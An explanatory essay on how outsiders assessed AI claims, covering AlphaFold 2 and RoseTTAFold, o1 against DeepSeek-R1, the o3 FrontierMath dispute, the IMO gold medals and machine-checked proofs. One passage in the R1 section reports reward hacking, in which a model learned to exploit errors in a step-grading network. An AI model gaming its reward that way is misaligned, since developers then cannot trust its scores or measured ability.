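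He had worried that the median might be high because the 2020 targets were easy, but the organisers had measured their difficulty and found them harder than in the previous few rounds. He had also worried that a good median might hide some very bad predictions, but when he saw all 93 scores, only five were below 70. Two of these were for proteins whose shapes experimenters had measured by a technique often used on floppy molecules. The other three were for proteins that form part of a larger complex, which AlphaFold 2 was not designed to predict.

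AlQuraishi noticed that the researchers closest to the problem accepted AlphaFold 2's success most readily, even though it had made parts of their own work obsolete. Reactions were more mixed in fields further away. An expert who concedes a rival's success against their own interest is a good witness by Goldman's test of interests and biases. These researchers also best understood how hard it was to do well in the contest by chance.

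The structural biologist Stephen Curry was more sceptical at first. He published a post on Occam's Typewriter (2020) on 2 December, then corrected it ten days later. He wrote that his point about the accuracy scores was strictly true, but that he had missed the more important point that a higher score broadly means a closer match to the experimental shape. He also deleted a joke comparing the program to a satnav and referred readers to AlQuraishi's post. Having a detailed public account by someone closer to the field probably helped him make the correction.

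The remaining doubts were mostly about what the test had not covered. AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the structures of ordinary single chains, given a list of related sequences. He did not know how well it would predict the effect of a small mutation or help to design new proteins, and he expected little short-term effect on drug discovery. Lupas and colleagues pointed out that a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, moves and recognises its partners, none of which AlphaFold 2 predicted. *DeepMind and CASP14*, from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), noted that experimental structures themselves change with temperature and that measuring a structure's precision was "a big topic", which complicates any claim that a prediction is as good as an experiment.

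### The guesses and the published design

DeepMind disclosed much less about the method than about the results. Its two talks after the 2018 contest had given enough detail for many groups to reproduce its work right away, but AlQuraishi complained that the 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". He still tried to work out the design, and warned that he could be very wrong.

AlQuraishi started with how earlier programs had used evolutionary evidence. They collected related proteins from many species and lined up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, the residues there probably touch in the folded protein. The first AlphaFold, like its rivals, reduced this evidence to summary statistics, predicted the distances between residues from them, and then used a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted those distances. AlQuraishi thought the new program worked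 on the raw sequences, using *attention*, a technique in which a network learns which parts of its input to weight most heavily. He also concluded, from an explicit statement in the slides, that DeepMind trained the whole system *end to end*, adjusting every part together to improve the final shape.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, published the full design on 15 July 2021.

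| Part of the design | AlQuraishi's guess, December 2020 | Published design, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from related proteins | Raw sequences | Raw sequences |
| What the network refines before building a shape | A map of predicted distances between residues | A richer, learned description of each pair of residues |
| Number of rounds | A few hundred | 48 blocks, each run four times, or 192 |
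| Keeping the distances consistent | Unknown | Updates that compare three residues at a time |
| Getting from pairs of residues to a 3D shape | Unknown | All residues start at one point, and the network learns to move them |
| Refining the 3D shape | A network whose results do not depend on which way the protein is turned, probably similar to a published one | A new network with that property |
| Extra training on the program's own predictions | Not mentioned | About 350,000 sequences, from which DeepMind kept the confident predictions |

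AlQuraishi got the main ideas right, though several were already in DeepMind's slides. He also recognized what he didn't know. For example, he wrote that it was unclear how AlphaFold 2 avoided predicting combinations of distances that no real object could have. If residue A is 3 ångströms from B and B is 3 from C, then A cannot be 10 from C. The published design passes information around triangles of residues, which helps keep the three distances consistent.

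He missed the extra training altogether, although it considerably improved accuracy. A diagram may partly show an addition to the network's structure, but outsiders could hardly have inferred from the slides that DeepMind had trained the final network partly on an earlier network's output.

AlQuraishi was also puzzled by how much computing the program used. DeepMind said that one prediction took 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours to days. He thought the design, as he understood it, could not need that much unless the team was running it repeatedly from different random starting points. A 2021 news story reposted by Portside reported that the released version was about 16 times faster than the one in the contest, so he had been right that the basic design could run with much less.

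### Building RoseTTAFold from a talk

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in CASP14, tried to build a similar system without waiting for DeepMind's paper. Minkyung Baek, a researcher there, told Endpoints News that DeepMind's announcement "felt like I just lost my job" (*"They have shown that this is not some impossible thing"*).

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas they took from DeepMind's presentation: starting from the raw sequences, using attention, passing information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances, refining the atoms' positions directly in three dimensions, and training everything end to end. The presentation did not cover how to connect these parts, so the group tried many arrangements. A version with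 two parallel tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, did considerably better than the laboratory's own CASP14 method. The group then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates and let all three exchange information throughout. This version, which they called RoseTTAFold, worked best.

Baek and colleagues posted their results in June 2021, and their final paper appeared the same day as DeepMind's. Baker credited DeepMind. "Our work is really based on their advances," GeekWire quoted him as saying. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* announced that the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. The paper itself more cautiously described the accuracy as approaching AlphaFold 2's.

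On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat every method the group compared it with except AlphaFold 2. Its predictions with an estimated accuracy above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average error of 2.6 ångströms. According to AlQuraishi's figures, three-quarters of all AlphaFold 2 predictions had an error below 2.5 ångströms. An average and a quartile are not quite comparable, but the gap was still substantial.

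This comparison was not blind, since the CASP14 contest was over and the group could have favoured arrangements that happened to suit its targets. Baek and colleagues therefore also entered RoseTTAFold in CAMEO, a continuous blind contest that tests automated prediction servers on structures as experimenters submit them to the public database. Over about five weeks and 69 medium and hard proteins, RoseTTAFold beat all the other servers in the comparison. AlphaFold 2 was not among them, so the evidence of how close RoseTTAFold came to it was still not blind. The group also used RoseTTAFold to solve four sets of X-ray measurements that earlier methods could not, much as Lupas's group had done with AlphaFold 2.

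Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the remaining gap, including their own smaller computers, differences in design, and the greater computing power DeepMind used for each prediction. Outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. The extra training may also have contributed. The group also thought, reasonably, that AlphaFold 2 dealt with three-dimensional coordinates only after it had finished with the sequences and distances. That is true of a single pass, but DeepMind's paper showed that the program feeds its finished shape back in and starts again.

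This laboratory evidently gained a great deal from one short presentation because it already had most of what it needed: a leading program of its own, the same public data and years of experience. Other researchers had also published a network of the type needed for the three-dimensional step. The group learned from the presentation which of many plausible ideas to combine, but a newcomer could have watched it and still been unable to build anything.

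Some of the benefit came from the contest result rather than the talk. AlQuraishi wrote that before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew a solution was possible. A laboratory that knows a goal is reachable will keep working through failures that might otherwise make it give up. No one can say how Baker's group would have done with the scores alone, but it would have had many more combinations to try.

The reconstruction also tested what DeepMind had said. If a strong group had tried all five ideas and gained nothing, outsiders could reasonably have suspected that DeepMind had left out the important part. RoseTTAFold's success is good evidence that DeepMind's talk, though vague, had described ideas that mattered.

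### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

At the end of 2020 AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to turn next to complexes of several molecules. He also suspected that it would work seriously on how proteins bind to small molecules, which include most drugs, and that some of that work might be "entirely locked up from view" for commercial reasons. He was largely right about both.

In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. The journal article described the method in detail but came without the code, which DeepMind released for academic use six months later. Briefly's *'An AlphaFold 4'* reports that by early 2026 several groups had built similar systems that came close to matching AlphaFold 3, and mentions Boltz-2, an open-source model from scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.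 These groups had a much easier task than Baker's because they worked from a full description rather than from slides.

Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 did not debut in a blind contest. The AlphaFold 3 article relied mainly on structures that were already public but newer than the program's training data. That is a reasonable test if the developer keeps strictly to the cut-off date, but outsiders could not check this without the code and training records. However, a biologist with an unpublished structure could enter its sequence into DeepMind's free web server and compare the prediction with the known structure. At first the server accepted only a short list of small molecules, so outsiders could not use it to test predictions for most potential drugs, which were commercially the most important part of the claim.

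On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. It published its results in a 27-page technical report but did not release the system or its methods. An Endpoints News article carried by Patsnap Synapse reported the company's claim that IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate at predicting how proteins fit together with drugs and with antibodies. Scientific American reported that the results had impressed specialists, but that scientists developing open-source tools had to guess how to achieve similar results. Baker's group had far more to work with from DeepMind's 2020 slides.

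The published evidence for IsoDDE consists of benchmark scores that the company reported itself. Dubach explains in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that one benchmark, Runs N' Poses, tests whether a system can handle proteins unlike those it has seen before. That makes it harder to pass by memorising, but the answers are public, so it is not a blind test. Outsiders have to trust that the company kept those answers, and anything closely similar, out of the training data. The company also chose what to report, describing its announcement as "a glimpse at a subset" of what the system can do.

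Outside experts have no particular reason to suspect that the company is wrong about this. It grew out of DeepMind, whose earlier claims about protein structure held up very well, and that record should considerably raise their estimate of the system's prospects. But the record came from public tests and detailed papers, and the more a developer relies on it instead of new tests and papers, the less experts can learn from it about the latest system.

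A blind test of IsoDDE would be easy to arrange. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures of proteins bound to experimental drugs. One of them could send Isomorphic Labs the sequences and the chemical formulas, and an independent scientist could score the predictions. Isomorphic Labs would reveal nothing about its methods. As with Cyc, the lack of such a test should therefore count against the claim more than the secrecy about the design, if it continues. Commercial partners may have tested the system privately, but the public can't use unpublished results. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion, partly from its existing backer Alphabet. The investment is some evidence that informed people were impressed, but it doesn't give outsiders any scores.

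Even a perfect result would leave the company's larger ambition untested. Dubach pointed out after the February announcement that the US regulator had never approved a drug discovered by AI. A drug can bind to its target exactly as predicted and still fail because it is toxic or because the target matters little in the disease. Clinical trials, which are often blind tests too, will eventually show whether Isomorphic Labs' drugs work. Most drugs that enter trials fail, whoever designed them, so it would take results from quite a few drugs to show whether IsoDDE had improved the odds.

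## OpenAI's o1: guessing a hidden method

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's design less than eight months after its contest result. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, a language model it announced in September 2024, but it let ChatGPT users try an early version, o1-preview, straight away. Outsiders could see that the new model was much better at mathematics, but they spent months guessing how OpenAI had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and a detailed description of its training method, which was simpler than most of the guesses.

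### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that o1 writes a long *chain of thought*, a text in which it works through a problem, before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. The company did not explain what earned a reward.

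Two charts showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, rose steadily with the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and with the computing o1 used to think about each question. Both charts plotted computing on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing rather than adding a fixed amount.

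On the 2024 exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the questions on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI used a "learned scoring function" to rank 1,000 answers.

OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview, but users would see only a summary that the model wrote. The company gave several reasons for hiding the full reasoning, including competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the unaltered reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people.

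### The candidate methods

In late 2024 the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, set out four methods that might explain o1. They started from one sentence in OpenAI's post, which described a reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to think "using its chain of thought in a highly data-efficient training process". They took "reinforcement learning" to mean that the rewards came from problems with checkable answers. "Chain of thought" suggested that the extra thinking happened in the text the model wrote, and "data-efficient" suggested a limited set of problems. They also drew on published research, conversations with experts and rumours on social media.

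The simplest candidate was guess and check. The model writes many chains of thought for a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model then trains on the chains that ended correctly. In symbols, training tries to increase

Σ log E[P(correct answer | x, z)]

where x is a problem, z is a chain of thought, E is the average over the chains the model might write, and the sum runs over all the problems. OpenAI's training chart fitted this well, since more computing would buy more guesses to learn from, and the method had worked in published experiments. But Rush and Ritter knew of no evidence that it would teach a model to plan or to correct itself. They also thought it an inefficient way to search for good solutions.

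Another possibility was that OpenAI had used *process rewards*, which reward single steps, as well as rewarding final answers. A developer can estimate process rewards without human markers by letting the model finish an incomplete solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. If six of eight attempts succeed from one point, but only one of eight succeeds after the next step, that step was probably a mistake. A second network can learn to predict these success rates and then judge steps in problems that come without answers.

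OpenAI's use of a learned scoring function seemed to support this idea, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had disclosed that the function chose among finished answers, which did not mean it was used in training, and o1 had scored 74% without it. A published chain of thought also seemed to support the idea. In it, o1-preview considered an option and then wrote "Is that a good explanation? Hmm.", as though the step-marker had become part of the model. OpenAI researchers had also published a well-known paper on process rewards in 2023. Its lead author, Hunter Lightman, later discussed o1 as a member of the o1 research team in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

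The most elaborate candidate was tree search in the manner of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero explores possible moves and replies as a branching tree, and trains on what it finds. In a language model each "move" would be a step of reasoning. A common rule for choosing which step to explore next is to take the one with the highest value of

w/N + α√(ln M / N)

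Here N is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is the number of those tries that led to a correct answer, and M is the number of times the search has visited the point before it. The constant α sets how strongly the rule favours rarely tried steps.

OpenAI's chart showed o1's accuracy rising with thinking time, which supported the idea that it used tree search, since game programs also play better when they search for longer. Noam Brown's presence on the o1 team may have encouraged the idea too, because he had built poker programs that relied on search. Rush and Ritter listed several points against it: the method is complicated, storing all the unfinished branches takes a lot of memory, and comments and rumours from OpenAI suggested that o1 worked differently.

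The remaining candidate, learning to correct, had the most direct support in OpenAI's post. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", and one of the sample texts contained the words "Wait, actually, this may not help us directly". A developer could teach this by training a model on texts that contain a mistake followed by its correction. One published method runs a tree search and records all of it, including the dead ends, as one text. But there was little evidence that such training worked well. A model might learn to ignore the failed attempt, or might practise correcting mistakes unlike its own.

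### Attempts to narrow the list

Several groups tried to reconstruct o1. Within a month of the announcement, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) had combined three of the ideas. The group used a step-level reward model to help build trees of reasoning, then turned the trees into long texts that included the errors and the backtracking. A model trained on just 327 of these texts scored about 8 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than one trained on direct solutions. The group called this training method "the most crucial component of O1 technology that we have successfully decoded".

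The experiment supports the training idea but not the claim to have decoded o1. The group compared two versions of its own small model, and it would have got the same result however OpenAI had trained o1. David Baker's laboratory was in a better position when it built RoseTTAFold, because DeepMind had at least told its audience which ideas AlphaFold 2 used.

In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues published a longer roadmap, *Scaling of Search and Learning*. They guessed that OpenAI had probably used process rewards for mathematics and programming, and had generated o1's training data by tree search or by picking the best of many samples. But they thought that when o1 answered a question, it more likely wrote one text and revised it as it went.

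Zeng and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's charts that o1 mainly relied on its own judgement within the text. If a program searches through very many answers for the one that a learned scorer rates highest, it tends to find answers that the scorer rates too highly, and accuracy can fall. But o1's accuracy kept rising with more thinking. The sample texts also read more like someone revising an attempt than like a search through separate branches.

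Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar view after changing his mind, without having seen o1's design. Four days after the announcement he described o1 as a system that searches while it answers, according to the reading notes on the website Personal Learnings. On 4 December, in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he instead described it as "one wacky, wonderful, long chain of thought" and blamed the launch for making people think otherwise.

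### DeepSeek's simpler recipe

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two models. The first, R1-Zero, is the more informative test of the guesses. DeepSeek started with a language model trained only to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek neither showed the model how to reason nor scored its individual steps.

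For each question the model wrote a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's main run. The training program compared each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and all have the right format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like the correct ones and less likely to write texts like the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

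This is closest to guess and check, except that R1-Zero also learned from its wrong answers. Its results removed the main objection to guess and check by showing that the self-correction that had suggested a special training method could develop from rewards for correct answers. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought and began to re-examine its own steps. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000 of 10,400.

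DeepSeek then built R1, whose output was more readable. DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand example chains of thought, then put it through two rounds of reinforcement learning, with more training on examples in between. The table gives DeepSeek's figures beside those for two versions of o1. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, commonest of 64 answers | GPQA Diamond |
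|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | not reported | not reported |
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 71.0% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| o1, September 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| R1, January 2025 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| o1, December 2024 | 79.2% | not reported | 75.7% |

The revised paper gives R1-Zero a slightly higher AIME score of 77.9%. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, R1-Zero scored 50.0% against o1's 63.4%, but R1 closed that gap. The 2024 AIME questions were already public and might have been in R1's training data, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 exam, which came out after the model was trained. R1 solved 75% of the questions and o1 solved 80%.

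DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and tree search, and reported why neither had worked. With process rewards, it was hard to define a "step" in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step was right. Automatic marking was unreliable, and people could not mark enough steps by hand. When a network did the marking, the model learned to exploit the network's errors, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*. Tree search was difficult because there are an enormous number of ways to continue a sentence. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also struggled to train a network that could judge unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search.

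Outsiders could easily have tested the simple method and wrongly rejected it. DeepSeek's early trials, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models repeated themselves more as their responses grew longer. The method worked once the team moved to larger models, the biggest of which had 671 billion parameters. A university group limited to small models by its computing budget might have tested the method competently, seen it fail, and concluded that OpenAI must be doing something cleverer.

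### Whether R1 was an independent test

Some people doubted that DeepSeek had done this unaided. In late January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the US president's adviser on AI, had said OpenAI had evidence of *distillation*, meaning that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of OpenAI's models. Sacks gave no details. If he was right, R1's abilities might have come partly from o1, and would be weaker evidence of what rewards for correct answers can do.

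DeepSeek replied in the revised paper that it had not deliberately used text from OpenAI's models to train its base model. It acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by those models. To check whether this mattered, it applied the same training to a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own version, which was trained in the usual way. The score is far below R1's, but the model could not have learned its reasoning from o1. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw chains of thought, which left much less to copy.

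Other laboratories then tried the recipe. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an outside expert named Tunstall said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples. But he thought the replications made it fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. The replications are better evidence than DeepSeek's denial because they do not depend on trusting DeepSeek.

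### What R1 does not reveal about o1

DeepSeek showed that a simple method was enough to get scores like o1's, but OpenAI may have used a different one. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model improve with more thinking time, and used no reinforcement learning of their own. They trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, and controlled how long it thought by cutting its reasoning short or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Accuracy that rises with thinking time is therefore poor evidence for any particular training method.

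R1 should still have changed an outsider's estimate substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert in December 2024 gave a 25% chance that OpenAI had mainly rewarded final answers. If OpenAI had, the method works, and a strong team like DeepSeek's would have had perhaps a 90% chance of succeeding with it. If OpenAI had used something else, the simple method might not have worked, so DeepSeek's chance might have been 40%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 43%, so it is still more likely than not that OpenAI used another method.

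OpenAI's staff have added a little evidence. In the talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (October 2024), three of its researchers largely repeated the original post's account of how o1 had learned to divide problems into smaller steps and correct errors. After R1 came out, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement deserves considerable weight because he knew how o1 worked and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. But he wrote only "some", so the other ideas could include process rewards or search.

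R1 did not show that the rejected methods were useless, and *DeepSeek-R1* warned readers against that conclusion. The team's network for marking steps was good at ranking finished answers, and tree search could improve a model's answers with the help of a network trained beforehand. But the team had failed to use either to keep improving the model itself. Tree search had already worked in AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, where a computer can check every step. In November 2025 DeepSeek went back to rewarding reasoning as well as answers. Its DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs using marks from a second model, which judged whether the argument was sound.

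### Good forecasts from doubtful explanations

An outsider could see that o1 had good prospects without identifying its method. In 2024 ARC Prize, which runs an abstract reasoning test for AI systems, guessed that o1's rewards came from one network judging another, and that the model searched or backtracked as it answered. DeepSeek later got similar results without such a judging network or a separate search. But ARC Prize also called the improvement with thinking time "the big new story", and that judgement has held up well. In ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, Lambert said that for o3, a successor to o1, OpenAI had increased the computing it used for reinforcement learning about tenfold.

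Forecasting o1's prospects was easier than explaining how it worked, because OpenAI's charts showed how accuracy changed with the amount of computing. The main question about its prospects was whether that trend would continue, and all four candidate methods gave some reason to expect that it would. So an expert who could not choose among the methods would have made much the same forecast as one who knew which was right. The charts covered only one exam and OpenAI had chosen to publish them, but people who used o1-preview could check that the improvement was real.

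Knowing the method would have helped more with other predictions, such as how soon competitors would catch up. Someone who thought o1 depended on a complicated search and a vast collection of graded reasoning steps would have expected them to need a long time. DeepSeek caught up about four months after OpenAI's announcement. It estimated that the reinforcement learning and other later training for both its models cost $294,000 in rented computing, not counting the much more expensive base model.

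The method also affects which tasks will improve fastest. Rewards for correct answers work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. OpenAI's unreleased models later produced important results in that field. For helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a neural network's scores as the reward, and when it trained too long on them, the scores rose while the model got worse at programming. There was a hint of this unevenness in OpenAI's post, which reported that human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some kinds of writing.

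## Unreleased mathematical models: judging by outputs that can be checked

When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, its most striking claim was a mathematics score that outsiders could not check. Since then, developers have increasingly announced proofs instead, which mathematicians can check without access to the model. In 2026 unreleased models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Outsiders could be certain that many of these results were correct, but they still did not know how often the models failed or how much help the models had.

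### The o3 score

The o3 score came from FrontierMath, whose problems Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. In a livestream quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that every other model then available scored below 2%. He said o3 had scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let it use a lot of computation on each problem.

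Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Even if it kept to that agreement, FrontierMath was a much less blind test for OpenAI than CASP had been for DeepMind.

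OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the model for speed. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested an early version of o3, found that the public model was different. Chen's figure was therefore probably accurate for a system that customers never received.

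The lower score is also mild evidence that OpenAI kept its promise not to train on Epoch AI's test. OpenAI presumably had the answers to most of the problems, and a model trained on them should have scored far above 10%. The 50 held-back solutions allow a more direct check on later models, because a model trained on leaked answers would do worse on those problems than on the rest. But a score on only 50 problems is imprecise. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, luck typically moves its score by about 6 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 13 points or more would be strong evidence of a leak.

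Both o3 scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the institute corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems in June 2026 because of errors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the corrected test. The gap between 25% and 10% was a good reason to distrust developers' scores, but anyone who took it as a sign of slow progress in mathematics made the same mistake as most of the forecasters Todd scored.

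### Two gold medals

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students try to solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved the same five problems, earning 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for a gold medal. Scientific American noted that only 26 of the 630 contestants had done better. The table compares Google's account, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), with OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

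| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded the proofs | IMO coordinators, who also mark students' work | Three former medallists, who had to agree |
| What the company published | All five solutions | All five solutions |
| Conditions it described | The 4.5-hour limit and problems in ordinary language | Two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet |
| Help it described | Solutions to other problems and general hints | None |
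| Plans for release | Trusted testers first, then subscribers | Nothing this good at mathematics for several months |

Google's choice of graders looks more convincing, but some people at the event disputed how official the grading was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and discuss marks with one another and with team leaders. The blogger sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set the test conditions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score but, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, said that the organisation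 "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the models used.

Both companies published their proofs, so any competent mathematician could mark them again, and the choice of graders mattered less than it usually would. One person who replied to the coordinator had read both companies' answers to three of the problems and thought all of them would probably get full marks, although one of OpenAI's was roundabout.

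Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, was more concerned about the test conditions. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in an easier form, or lets them use textbooks and the internet. The leader might also let all six students work together, steer them away from dead ends, and submit only the best answer. If nobody finds a good answer, the leader quietly withdraws the team. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might miss a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably win gold. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the competitors chose their own test methods. He said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed before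 the competition.

Choosing the best of many attempts can overstate a system's ability even more here than in a single demonstration, because each model needed five correct proofs for its medal. Suppose a model writes a correct proof on 20% of its attempts at each of five problems. With one attempt per problem, its chance of solving all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If it makes 20 attempts at each and can recognise a correct proof, the chance is (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁵, or about 94%. Google wrote that its model explored several solutions in parallel, and neither company disclosed how much computing it had used.

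Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Tao in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. He accepted the objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models of similar ability. He said Tao's complaint was like grading a talking horse's grammar. He argued that most high-school students would still score zero even with every advantage on Tao's list except formal proof software, internet searches and very obvious hints.

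Mowshowitz was right that the published proofs were remarkable whatever the conditions. But his reply depends on the companies' word that the models had no outside tools, which the proofs cannot confirm. Neither company published its prompts, and a prompt can give away a lot. Someone who replied to the coordinator said they would call it cheating if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for the fourth problem.

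The proofs were also poor evidence of how fast AI was improving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. OpenAI claimed that the important advance was a general method rather than one designed for the IMO. Marcus complained in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company had given any substantial information about its system's design or training. A sceptic in the discussion of OpenAI's announcement pointed out that the proofs could have come from either a general method or one that works only where answers are easy to verify.

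### What a computer can check

The most important results of 2026 concerned problems that nobody had solved before, so there was no answer key to leak. Some were very easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom mention in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, if polynomial formulas move the points in space and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can move every point back. Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the formulas send two different points to the same place, which means no formula can move both back.

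Most proofs are much longer, and developers increasingly translate them into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, and anyone can repeat the check.

A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone defined "fluid flow" in a way that nothing satisfied, a theorem about all such flows would be true but worthless. Checking the statement takes much less time than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* pointed out that a reader had to check only twelve statements, rather than 249 pages, for a set of results OpenAI published in August 2026. The reader should also check the list of axioms, in case someone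 has assumed what they were supposed to prove.

In September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite while a smooth outside force acts on it. A breakdown without such a force would be a stronger result, so a reader needs the exact statement to tell which was proved. The proof is correct, but mathematicians have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans".

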